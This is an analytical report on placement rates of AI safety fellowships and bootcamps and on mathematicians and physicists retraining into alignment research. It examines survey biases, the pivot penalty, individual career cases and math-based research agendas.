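| Program | People followed | Method | Time since the program | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, rounds 4 to 6 | 101 participants | Outside evaluators searched public records | Varied | Plausible change of career toward AI safety research | 8% |
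| MATS, first four programs | 72 of about 157 alumni | Survey | Less than one year to more than two | Alignment work in a job or internship, or independently | 78% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows | Survey and interviews | About five months | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS, programs 4 to 8 | 106 alumni | Survey | None to about two years | Work at an AI safety organization | Unclear (see below) |
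| Nine fellowships | 647 LinkedIn profiles | AI tools and personal judgment | Mixed, including current fellows | Work in AI safety, with no formal definition | About 80% |
| ARENA, rounds 5, 6 and 8 | 81 participants | Survey | None | Confirmed full-time AI safety work within four months | 22%, most of them arranged before the course |
| Anthropic fellows | Past cohorts | Company's own count | Not stated | Full-time AI safety job at Anthropic | Over 35% |

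### Five success rates for one camp

Reported success rates range from 8% to about 80%. Much of that gap comes from how success is defined, since the rates for AI Safety Camp alone span almost the whole range.

| Definition | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plausibly changed career toward AI safety | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
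| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| Any writing on the subject, including forum posts | 67 of 101 | 66% |
| Current work or side project in AI safety | 17 of 24 | 71% |

The last row comes from a survey that about a tenth of all past participants answered. The other rows come from the evaluators' own search. They chose the fourth, fifth and sixth camps because all three took place online and enough time had passed for later research to appear. They ignored publications that grew out of the camp project, which left 21 people who had published on AI for the first time. They then excluded anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

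A mathematician who wrote a first AI paper after the camp would be among the 21. The evaluators don't say whether they treated mathematics or physics as a related field, so it's unclear whether the same person would be among the eight. Someone who took an engineering job in AI safety and never published would be in neither group.

Holton and Yagudin were 70% confident in their range of 5–10%. With eight successes among 101 people, chance alone produces a 70% range of about 5–11%, so their range does not account for possible mistakes in judging who would have entered the field anyway.

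Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, about twice the rate the evaluators found by looking people up. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The evaluators trusted the survey less than their own search because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. If the camp changed none of the other 225 participants' careers, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

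Arb had ties to the camp. Its directors had attended it and had friends in the community, and the camp's organizers commented on the report before publication. The evaluation's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb. However, Holton, who did the investigation, had expected almost everyone to be heading for AI safety already and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

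The evaluators also estimated what each new researcher cost:

cost per researcher = yearly budget / (participants per year × share who become researchers)

The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the evaluators assumed 100 participants. If the camp brought 5–10% of them into the field, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. For comparison, the evaluators calculated that a year of retraining on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, cost an average of $53,000. But the camp comes early in a career, and someone it brings into the field may still need such a grant later, in which case a funder pays both amounts for the same researcher.

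### Why fellowships have higher rates

A camp for newcomers can be expected to place fewer people in jobs than a fellowship that people attend shortly before starting a job. Some people attend more than one program. In Clay's data, nine people moved directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS, 13 between MATS and the mentoring program SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If someone goes from the camp to MATS and then gets a job, both programs can count that person as a success, although more time passed between the camp and the job.

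MATS also turns most applicants away. Kidd, who helps run it, once put the acceptance rate at about 15%, and by 2026 it was below 6%. He described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom had already worked on AI safety. If he is right, many accepted applicants could probably have entered the field without MATS, so part of its placement rate is probably a selection effect. Kidd thinks the alternatives were poor. Without programs like MATS, he expects junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope a mentor answers their emails. Some would presumably succeed, though nobody has counted how many.

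The definitions also differ. Holton and Yagudin tried to exclude people who were already on their way into AI safety, while MATS counted everyone who described their current work as alignment research. If 70 of every 100 MATS fellows would have ended up doing such work anyway, a placement rate of 78% would mean eight additional researchers per 100 fellows, the same as at the camp. The true number could be much higher or lower than 70, so the two rates don't show which program adds more researchers to the field.

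### The 85 alumni who didn't answer

The 72 people who answered MATS's 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 72/0.46 ≈ 157 in all. Of those who answered, 78%, or 56 people, were doing alignment work. The other 85 alumni could have been doing anything. If none of them did alignment work, the true share was

56/157 ≈ 36%,

and if all of them did, it was

(56 + 85)/157 ≈ 90%.

The 78% also includes the 29% of respondents who did research independently. Only 49%, about 35 people, had a job or internship in alignment. Among all participants, the true share with such a job or internship was between 22% and 76%.

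Neither extreme is likely. If the 85 alumni who didn't answer were half as likely to be doing alignment work as those who did, about 33 of them would be doing it, and the overall share would be 57%.

Those who answered the 2024 survey and those who ignored it may have been more alike than that. In a call for applicants to its summer 2026 program, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS announcement for the program applied the figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out those who had had the least time to find a job. If MATS traced nearly all of these people, the ones who ignored the 2024 survey can't have done much worse than those who answered. If the 80% comes from another voluntary survey, it has the same weakness as the 78%. The 80% also counts security work, so its definition is broader.

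The extension study has similar limits, because half of the 36 fellows didn't respond. Eleven of the 18 who did were working full-time on AI safety, so the share of all 36 was between 31% and 81%. The fellows were also a select group within MATS, because they needed a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a strong research plan to stay on. MATS accepted 72% of those who applied.

### A survey with numbers that don't fit

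The 2025 survey is less useful than its size suggests because MATS's written summary and table disagree. Of the 123 people who answered, MATS analyzed 106 by program. The share working at AI safety organizations is "50–80%+" across programs in the summary, but 83% to 100% in the table. Weighted by the number of respondents, the table's average is about 95%, or 101 people.

The table also puts about 86 of the 106 respondents at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. At least 81 people (101 + 86 − 106) would have to be in both categories. Safety researchers at a company like Anthropic could reasonably belong to both, but 81 is hard to believe. In the extension study a year earlier, only one of 18 people was known to have joined a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. The 2025 table puts all 18 respondents from the latest extension at frontier labs, although that extension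 must have only just begun.

Respondents may have been able to select several kinds of organization they had worked with, or someone may have made a mistake processing the answers. Missing answers don't explain the problem, because MATS counted them as "no", which would make the percentages too low. Until MATS explains the table, neither the 95% nor the summary's 50–80% can be used as a placement rate.

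The publication figures are more believable. In every group from the fourth to the seventh program, 64–100% of respondents had published something since MATS. In the two groups from the eighth, held in summer 2025, the figures were 40% and 33%, but these people had had much less time to write anything. Recent alumni must also have had less time to find jobs, so a placement rate that combines all cohorts will fall when a program grows quickly, even if each cohort eventually does as well as the one before.

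### Jobs people had already

ARENA's job figures are the easiest to misread because they include people who had jobs or offers before the course began. At the end of the fifth round, in 2025, 8 of 28 participants had confirmed full-time work in AI safety, but ARENA notes that most of the eight already had it before the course. In the sixth round, 4 of 27 had confirmed offers, though ARENA says some may have been to continue existing work. In the eighth round, in 2026, 6 of 26 had confirmed offers, and all six had them before they arrived. The course may still have made these people better at their jobs.

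Another six participants in the eighth round were in hiring processes, two of them because they had been at ARENA or in the London office that hosts it. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had been hired yet. For the seventh round, ARENA lists no confirmed jobs. It reports that four participants were in hiring processes, one of them because of the course, and that almost everyone else was applying or planning to apply.

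A survey on the last day is too early to show what the course did for people who arrived without a job. ARENA could survey participants again after a year, and someone could look up those who didn't reply, as Holton and Yagudin did. Following up with the eighth round would be particularly informative, since many of its participants were doctoral students and postdocs hoping to leave academia.

Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret because it counts only people who joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. More than 200 people have taken part in its four-month program since early 2025, and over 35% of those from past cohorts were hired this way. Others found safety jobs elsewhere, so the total placement rate must be higher, but Anthropic doesn't give a number for them. Anthropic names physics and mathematics among the backgrounds of its successful fellows but doesn't report how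 many came from each.

The company chooses the fellows, supervises them for four months and then decides whom to hire, so the fellowship is partly a long job trial. Fellows from other programs had a harder time in 2024. Most people in the MATS extension wanted to join an existing organization, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a frontier lab and did so. In a survey near the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 respondents worried about their technical readiness, including whether they had the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs ask for. Mathematicians and many physicists would presumably have the same worry.

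### Forms of attrition

Some people drop out after being selected but before the program starts. ARENA selected 102 people through its normal process for its fifth, seventh and eighth rounds, and 22 of them (22%) couldn't attend. The reasons included visas and availability in the fifth round, and were "personal circumstances" in the later two. Some of these people may have attended a later round, so the permanent loss is probably smaller.

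Others finish a fellowship and then do another. In Clay's data, 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship afterward and 80 (12.4%) had done one before, with 13 people in both groups. The share who did another afterward was 6.9% for MATS, 9.7% for PIBBSS and 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship that seems to lead into the others. Clay thought the overall rate was inefficient. A reader replied that if a fellowship pays for a career change, some people will need three months and others six. That seems reasonable for someone from pure mathematics who has to learn engineering as well as alignment. One MATS alumnus attended in 2023 but would have preferred 2024, because by then they had learned more machine learning at ARENA.

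These figures are probably too low. Clay counted only the programs people listed on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list less prestigious ones. His sample also included current fellows, who haven't had a chance to do another fellowship. But some people on a second fellowship may be about to get a job, and the data don't distinguish them from people who are struggling to find one.

Independent research, which made up 29% of the answers in the 2024 survey and 33% in the extension study, is difficult to classify. It may include both people who chose independence and have a year's grant and people living on savings while they apply for jobs. One respondent in 2024 had been applying for years to any AI safety job that fit their constraints, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. In the extension study, most of those considering independent research were worried about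 its stability. Surveys would be more useful if they asked independent researchers who funds them and how much longer the funding will last.

Three of the 18 people in the extension study had no paid work five months after the program. MATS considered this partly its own failure. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in technical skill and research experience. It also pointed out that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

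The same study has a small sample and unclear categories. Its summary puts 6% of the 18 respondents, or one person, at technical safety organizations, but the main text puts about 17%, or three people, at established organizations. Both figures could be right if the other two joined organizations that do other work, and one person did take a technical job outside safety at a frontier lab.

Academics who return to a university do not necessarily leave the field. One respondent to the 2024 survey had gone back to academia as a postdoc, worked mainly on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Four of the 18 people in the extension study were doing PhDs. PIBBSS's 2024 fellows included a mathematics professor who kept his post and planned to continue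 with the research, so he would be counted as a failure if success were defined as changing employers.

Finally, some participants go on to build more capable AI. Clay estimated that roughly 4.5% of the people in his data, or about 30, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Many in the field would consider this worse than a return to physics, because the programs would have trained people for the work that creates the risk. The estimate could be too high or too low, since job titles often don't show what people work on.

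MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 survey worked on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72. The first figure counted five people, but two hadn't completed one of the programs in question and two others had answered too late to be in the statistics. MATS said that two of the three who had completed a program were doing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at Anthropic, and that one of these also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator and described the work as boosting AI safety. The 1.4% figure is probably too low, because alumni who have left safety research have little reason to answer a survey from a safety program.

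### No results by subject

None of these studies reports placement by discipline. PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from the natural and social sciences, comes closest because it published the backgrounds of its first fellows. About four of the 20 fellows in 2022 came from physics, biophysics, network theory or complex systems, and the others from subjects such as neuroscience, philosophy and biology. PIBBSS believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 but didn't say which 12, so it is unclear how many of them, if any, came from the physics group.

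Before that first fellowship, PIBBSS had worried that people from such varied fields might be less likely than others to commit to alignment. The organizers saw no sign of this in 2022 but thought it was too early to tell. After the 2023 fellowship, PIBBSS was pleasantly surprised by how many of the 18 fellows stayed committed to work on AI risk. Some joined safety organizations, others taught university courses on the subject, and some became PIBBSS affiliates. PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by early 2025, and its funding request lists the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI among their employers. Neither the account of the 2023 fellowship nor the funding request gives the number of people who took each path, so they show that scientists can make the change but not how often they do. Iliad's first students finished only in spring 2026, so any job figures for them would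 cover a few months at most.

The missing table would have a row for each background, with pure mathematics, theoretical physics, and experimental or computational physics kept apart, because these groups start with different skills. Computer scientists and software engineers would need rows too, for comparison. For each group, it would show how many people

- applied, received an offer, attended and finished;
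- had paid full-time alignment work after one year and after three, and whether it was theory, experiments or engineering;
- were doing independent research, another fellowship or a PhD;
- had returned to their old subject, joined AI development outside safety, or had no work;
- could not be traced.

The last item lets readers calculate bounds like those for MATS. The table should also include later outcomes for rejected applicants with similar backgrounds, to help separate the effects of training from those of selection.

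One program may have too few participants to fill in the table. A study needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between placement rates of 60% and 75%. If a fifth of MATS's 631 fellows since 2021 came from mathematics or physics, there would be only about 126, and fewer in each row. Several programs would have to combine their records and agree on one definition of a placement.

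Starting with Clay's dataset would take less work. He lists the effect of academic background among the questions it could help answer, and he shares the data on request. LinkedIn profiles usually include degree subjects, so one person could probably sort the 647 fellows by discipline in a few weeks. The result would be incomplete. Clay has profiles for 218 MATS fellows, about half of the 446 whom MATS had trained by then, and people who left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles. The data also excludes everyone who never got into a fellowship, so the programs would have to use their own admissions records for those people.

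## What happens when established researchers change field

Placement counts combine new graduates with people who already had research careers. Established mathematicians and physicists bring more to alignment than new graduates do, but they also give up more, often including a permanent post. Nobody appears to have tracked a large group of them as they moved into the field. The best statistics cover scientists in general, most of whom moved between subjects unrelated to AI.

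### The pivot penalty

The largest study is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It covers about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020, as well as US patents. To measure how far a paper was from its author's earlier work, the team compared the journals it cited with the journals the author had cited before. They wrote each set of citations as a list of numbers, one per journal, and calculated

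pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the old and new lists. The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the lists have no journal in common.

Suppose an algebraic geometer has taken 80% of her references from one mathematics journal and 20% from a physics journal. Her first alignment paper takes 20% from the mathematics journal and 80% from a machine learning journal. The pivot is then

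1 − (0.8 × 0.2) / 0.68 ≈ 0.76.

If a mathematician divides her references equally between mathematics and machine learning, the pivot is only 0.31. By this measure, applying a familiar theory to neural networks is a much smaller move than starting to run experiments on chatbots.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. In recent data, about 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest from it. This gap, called the *pivot penalty*, has grown over five decades. It appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and neither funding nor collaborators removed it.

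Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay, since people whose work is going badly have more reason to leave. The team therefore looked at outside events that pushed or pulled researchers into new work, including the retraction of a paper that other scientists had been building on and the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers who moved further did worse in these cases too.

The pandemic is the closer comparison with alignment, because it also drew outsiders to an urgent problem. But someone who took up COVID-19 research in 2020 was competing with virologists and epidemiologists who could draw on decades of knowledge. Alignment has far fewer experts and a shorter literature. When Soares wrote his guide in 2014, a newcomer could catch up on corrigibility by reading a paper or two. Newcomers to a young field should therefore be at less of a disadvantage, although the disadvantage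 increases as the field grows.

Citations are also a poor measure of success in alignment. Many researchers post their work on forums, and a paper can be popular without making any AI system safer. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study thought the authors had given too little attention to the benefits of pivoting, and questioned their use of journals instead of fields. The reviewer was also concerned about the timing of rewards, because if people do their best work several years after a move, their first papers will make the move look worse than it was.

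An earlier study, *Become a better you* (2021), compared scientists' early papers with their late ones and found the opposite pattern. Those who had changed direction most also improved most in impact. Both results could be right, because a comparison of early and late papers leaves out people who changed subject and then stopped publishing. The study also measured improvement relative to where each person started, so going from 2 citations per paper to 4 counts as a 100% improvement, while going from 20 to 22 counts as only 10%. If people with weak early records were more likely to change direction, this would produce much of the pattern even if changing direction had no effect on impact.

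### The value of knowing an insider

The penalty for changing field also applies to people at the start of their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. These findings give little support to the idea that an outsider's fresh view makes up for missing background.

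However, a reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced the admissions penalty for outsiders by roughly three quarters. For example, if outsiders were 8 percentage points less likely than similar insiders to get an offer, such a reference would shrink the gap to about 2 points. The authors call this evidence suggestive. Applicants with such a reference have probably already worked with the person who wrote it, so the letter may indicate real preparation as well as a useful contact.

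In MATS's selection records, applicants with a referee from AI safety similarly had a much better chance of being selected than those with a referee from another science. A physicist planning the move may therefore gain more from a few months of work with an alignment researcher than from the same time spent reading alone. It could provide relevant research, a reference and a chance to find out whether the work suits them.

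### Physicists in biology

Molecular biology provides an encouraging precedent for bringing physicists into alignment. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to work on biology. There he met Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was already doing experiments on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. With Ellis's help, Delbrück produced a useful result within about two years. In 1939 they published a method for measuring how phages multiply.

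In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. It lasted about three weeks, similar to an alignment bootcamp. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, took it in 1947. Seymour Benzer, who had just finished a doctorate on semiconductors, took it in 1948.

Benzer needed much more than the course. He spent the next four years in other people's laboratories, at Oak Ridge, Caltech (with Delbrück) and Paris, while Purdue University kept his physics post open. In 1955, seven years after the course, he published a map of the fine structure of a phage gene. A survey on the last day of the course, and probably even one a year later, would have recorded an enthusiastic physicist with no biological results.

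The comparison with alignment has weak points. Phage experiments were cheap and produced results overnight, because each virus left a visible clear spot on a layer of bacteria. Delbrück had also persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same few phages, which made their results comparable. Experiments on small neural networks have some of these advantages, but theories about systems more capable than people cannot yet be tested on such systems.

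Physicists can also easily get too much credit. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, all trained in medicine, published the evidence that genes are made of DNA. Much of the phage group's reputation comes from its own members, who published a book of recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966. People who took the course and went back to physics had less reason to contribute to the book.

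### Jacob Tsimerman's two roles

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is the most famous mathematician to move into AI safety, and he has only just started. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects geometry and number theory. Right after the award, he announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. In September he announced a new organization, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is co-founder and scientific director.

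Jacob Tsimerman is most likely on leave from his professorship at the University of Toronto, though reports disagree about whether he gave it up. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) describes him as leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), an announcement of a podcast interview, also describes a decision to leave the post. But *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) and *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reported that he had taken leave. TOE, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after he was awarded the Fields Medal, also called the departure temporary. In September, Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* still described him as a Toronto professor.

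His position at OpenAI is less clear. According to Be Giant, MAISI isn't affiliated with a larger institution or company, so it isn't an OpenAI project. Neither Be Giant nor Hemmadi states whether he kept his OpenAI job when he took on the institute. He could hold both jobs, or he could have left OpenAI within weeks. A placement survey would count him as a success either way, but a record of who employs alignment researchers could list him under a frontier lab, a nonprofit or a university.

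When Tsimerman started in July, he had been watching AI with growing concern for about a decade. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, who had earlier published advice for mathematics students, wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. Classifying is familiar work for a mathematician, but the paper contains no theorem about how to prevent these outcomes. According to Cohen, Tsimerman had also moved away from number theory and stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI.

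He told the *Toronto Star* that safety was the most important question of our time and that a machine learning lab was the best place for him to work on it. Mathematics was also changing. In May 2026, an OpenAI model made a discovery on a geometry problem he had tried to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes him as someone who loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them, and who now fears for his field. He told TOE that he was grieving as he left.

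These motives affect estimates of what is lost when a mathematician changes field. The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", which assumes that Tsimerman would otherwise have kept doing what he does best. If AI systems take over much of that work, the career he gives up is worth less than it would have been ten years ago. The same is true for less famous mathematicians, some of whom may retrain because mathematics looks less rewarding, whether or not they are well suited to alignment.

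### A semester instead of a new career

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. Hemmadi reports initial funding of $10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Tsimerman (2026) argues in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematicians should be involved because a technology's theoretical foundations need precise and rigorous study. He also told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems without known answers. That is true of good research mathematicians, but they usually try to prove a statement that somebody has already made precise, and in alignment they may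 have to work out that statement first.

The format should reduce some of the difficulties of changing fields. Visitors can presumably return to their departments if the work doesn't suit them. They will meet people who know the field, and they will move as a group, with seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department. The institute wants to teach them existing theories quickly so that they don't each have to rediscover them.

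One semester may still be too short to change fields. Benzer had four years away from Purdue. A professor who spends the first two months of a semester learning how language models work has perhaps two left for research before returning to teaching and old collaborators.

MAISI intends to publish through lecture notes and blogs when journals would be too slow. Tsimerman says it isn't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. Forgoing credit is easier for him because he has a Fields Medal. A younger professor who needs publications for promotion may be taking a bigger risk by spending a semester on blog posts.

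The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a program from November 3 to December 12, 2025, for mathematicians who wanted to understand neural networks and their risks. The institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* lists the organizers as Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. Six weeks is enough to meet collaborators and choose a problem. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year posts, which allow time to finish a project. But they are for postdocs, so they don't help a professor who wants to keep a permanent job.

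Researchers can also avoid part of the penalty by working on problems that need what they already know. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, come from cryptography and other fields. They plan to define safety goals precisely and design systems with guarantees that people can analyze in advance, as cryptographers do for secure communication. The risk is that safety might not be definable as precisely as security is in cryptography.

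### Murfet, Hoogland and the founders of Simplex

Murfet, who trained as an algebraic geometer, kept his permanent post at the University of Melbourne when he began working on singular learning theory. His salary let him learn the new subject without a grant or a deadline. In 2020 he, Wei and others published *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good*, which argued that the theory was the right one for neural networks. He later gave up the post to work full-time at Timaeus, which applies the theory to alignment. By then he had several years of results and colleagues to join.

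This is probably the safest way for an academic to retrain, but few people can use it. A postdoc on a two-year contract, for example, can't spend a year learning statistics without publishing. Murfet could also keep using algebraic geometry, while a mathematician in a less relevant specialty would have had to give up more of what made them productive.

Jesse Hoogland changed field much earlier in his career. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics and went through MATS. In January 2023 he published a long explanation of singular learning theory, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. That summer, donors on the funding platform Manifund paid for a six-month project to test whether the theory could help researchers understand how networks develop during training. Hoogland, Murfet and two others launched Timaeus in October. In February 2024 Hoogland, Murfet, Wei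 and colleagues published evidence that small language models learn in distinct stages.

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who founded the research organization Simplex, were further along in their careers. Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had worked for years on computational mechanics. Shai came from neuroscience. Lightspeed Grants, a fund that made its first awards in 2023, paid for the start of their joint project. They continued the project while Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers was at MATS for part of that time. In April 2024 they reported that a small transformer's internal activity contained a geometric pattern that computational mechanics had predicted.

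The result came less than a year after the grant, but Riechers had already spent years on the theory. He mainly had to learn how to look for its predictions inside a transformer, and he worked with a partner who was used to studying brain activity. A topologist with the same grant but no theory about prediction would be unlikely to publish within a year.

These cases are not independent either. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has a mathematical background, helped found Timaeus and co-authored the Simplex result. Wei worked on both the 2020 paper with Murfet and the 2024 paper with Hoogland. The same small network found collaborators, funders and problems for several of the best-known newcomers. Their success is good evidence that a well-connected group can help mathematicians and physicists retrain, but it is little evidence of how someone who knows nobody in the field would do.

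### Two people who stopped

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, joined OpenAI's safety effort in 2022 while on leave from the University of Texas at Austin. He planned to stay for one year but stayed for two before returning to the university. His background is close to mathematics, and his blog posts about the experience are unusually frank.

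By November 2022 Aaronson had a method for marking text from a language model so that its developer could recognize it later. For each possible next token i, the model gives a probability pᵢ. The method uses a secret key to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token, and then picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Each token still has probability pᵢ of being chosen. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ behaves like a uniform random number, −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. The rates sum to 1, so event i happens first, and token i is chosen, with probability pᵢ. Readers therefore see nothing odd, but someone with the key can check whether the chosen tokens have suspiciously high values of rᵢ.

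Aaronson designed the watermarking scheme in only a few months because it required probability and some cryptography, which he already knew. But recognizing a model's text doesn't make the model pursue the right goals, so watermarking isn't alignment research in the strict sense. In a lecture that month, he recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for a formal definition of what it would mean for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had no answer. His experience suggests that an established theorist can quickly be useful on a problem close to mathematics and still make little progress on the problem that interested the employer.

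Even the useful result had limited effect at first. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a text watermarking tool but hadn't released it. Unlike a university theorist, who can publish a proof without anyone's permission, a theorist at a company also depends on its product decisions.

Richard Möhn's account is closer to what most newcomers face. In *I'm leaving AI alignment – you better stay* (2020), he described his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. He came from software, not mathematics or physics, and worked mostly on his own. He set out what independent research requires and how those requirements depend on one another, so that solving one problem at a time can fail. For example, a person may need results to get funding, but need funding to have time to produce them.

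Möhn didn't blame other people for the outcome and told readers not to take his departure as a reason to leave. His post is still more useful for planning a career than another success story, because it describes the point at which a motivated person decided that continuing wasn't worth it. Given the attrition in the program surveys, some mathematicians and physicists must have retrained through a program and then given up, but neither Möhn nor Aaronson is one of them. Those who did have little reason to publish an account that future employers will read.

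### Why the cases mislead

Readers who collect career stories will see far too many successes. Suppose 100 established researchers try to move into alignment and 10 succeed. Journalists or the researchers themselves write about 8 of the 10 successes, but only 3 of the other 90 publish an account of what went wrong. Someone who finds all 11 stories will see a success rate of

8/11 ≈ 73%,

although the true rate is 10%. Reading more stories doesn't help if they reach the public in the same way.

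The cases still show how a move can work. Murfet's university salary gave him time, for instance, and Riechers brought a theory with a prediction he could test. But people who failed may have had the same advantages. Finding out whether an advantage matters would require comparing how common it was among people who succeeded and people who didn't.

MAISI could start such a record with its first visitors. Before the semester begins, it could publish a list of everyone invited, with their specialties and reasons for coming, and commit to reporting on each person after one and three years. Thirty people would be too few for precise estimates, but the record would include those who returned to their old fields, such as number theory.

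## How the newcomers' training has shaped research agendas

Some researchers, including Murfet and Riechers, brought a theory with them into alignment and built an organization around it. At least four lines of alignment research are based on ideas from mathematics or physics. Researchers at MIRI used logic, Timaeus uses algebraic geometry, Simplex uses the physics of prediction, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a style of estimation common in number theory. All four are small. Most newcomers, whatever their degree, probably work on projects that a mentor proposed and a funder agreed to support.

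### A market in mathematical statements

An AI system that plans ahead has to predict what computer programs will do, including its own. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but the system may not have time to work it out, so it needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

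*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. It treats each mathematical statement as a stock that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probabilities as the prices. The standard requires that no fast trading strategy can earn unlimited profits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restricts this condition to traders with "finite risk tolerance".

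Suppose the market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. A trader who sells one share of each statement collects 20 cents per sale and pays out 10 cents on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. After 10,000 sales the profit is about $1,000, and it keeps growing. To meet the standard, the prices have to approach 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability a sensible person who couldn't compute the digits would assign.

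Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had made similar betting arguments for ordinary probability. The MIRI team added a limit on the bettor's computing time, an idea from complexity theory. Their main result is an algorithm that they prove meets the standard. On day n it combines many trading strategies into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gain never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, which may be one reason Garrabrant tells newcomers to learn fixed point theorems.

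The team also proved that the algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. This is relevant to the Löbian obstacle, because the system gains some trust in its later reasoning without proving that reasoning sound. But Garrabrant and colleagues considered the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power and doesn't choose actions, and the proofs describe its eventual behavior, with poor bounds on how long that takes to emerge.

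Some theorists still work on logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on it and calls it the "crown jewel" of its literature, and Iliad included it in a day on agent foundations in April 2026. But MIRI ended its agent foundations program in 2024 to focus on policy and public communication.

MIRI set its agenda before most of its researchers joined. Its workshops and reading list already centered on logic when it attracted people who liked such problems, including Garrabrant, who has a doctorate in mathematics. Their training influenced how they solved problems more than which problems they worked on.

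### Why flatter solutions win

Timaeus started from a theory, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, and looked for alignment questions it could answer. One is which of several equally accurate solutions training will find. This matters to developers because two networks can give the same answers on every test and still behave differently in a new situation. The theory relates the outcome to how much a network's parameters can vary around each solution without making it less accurate.

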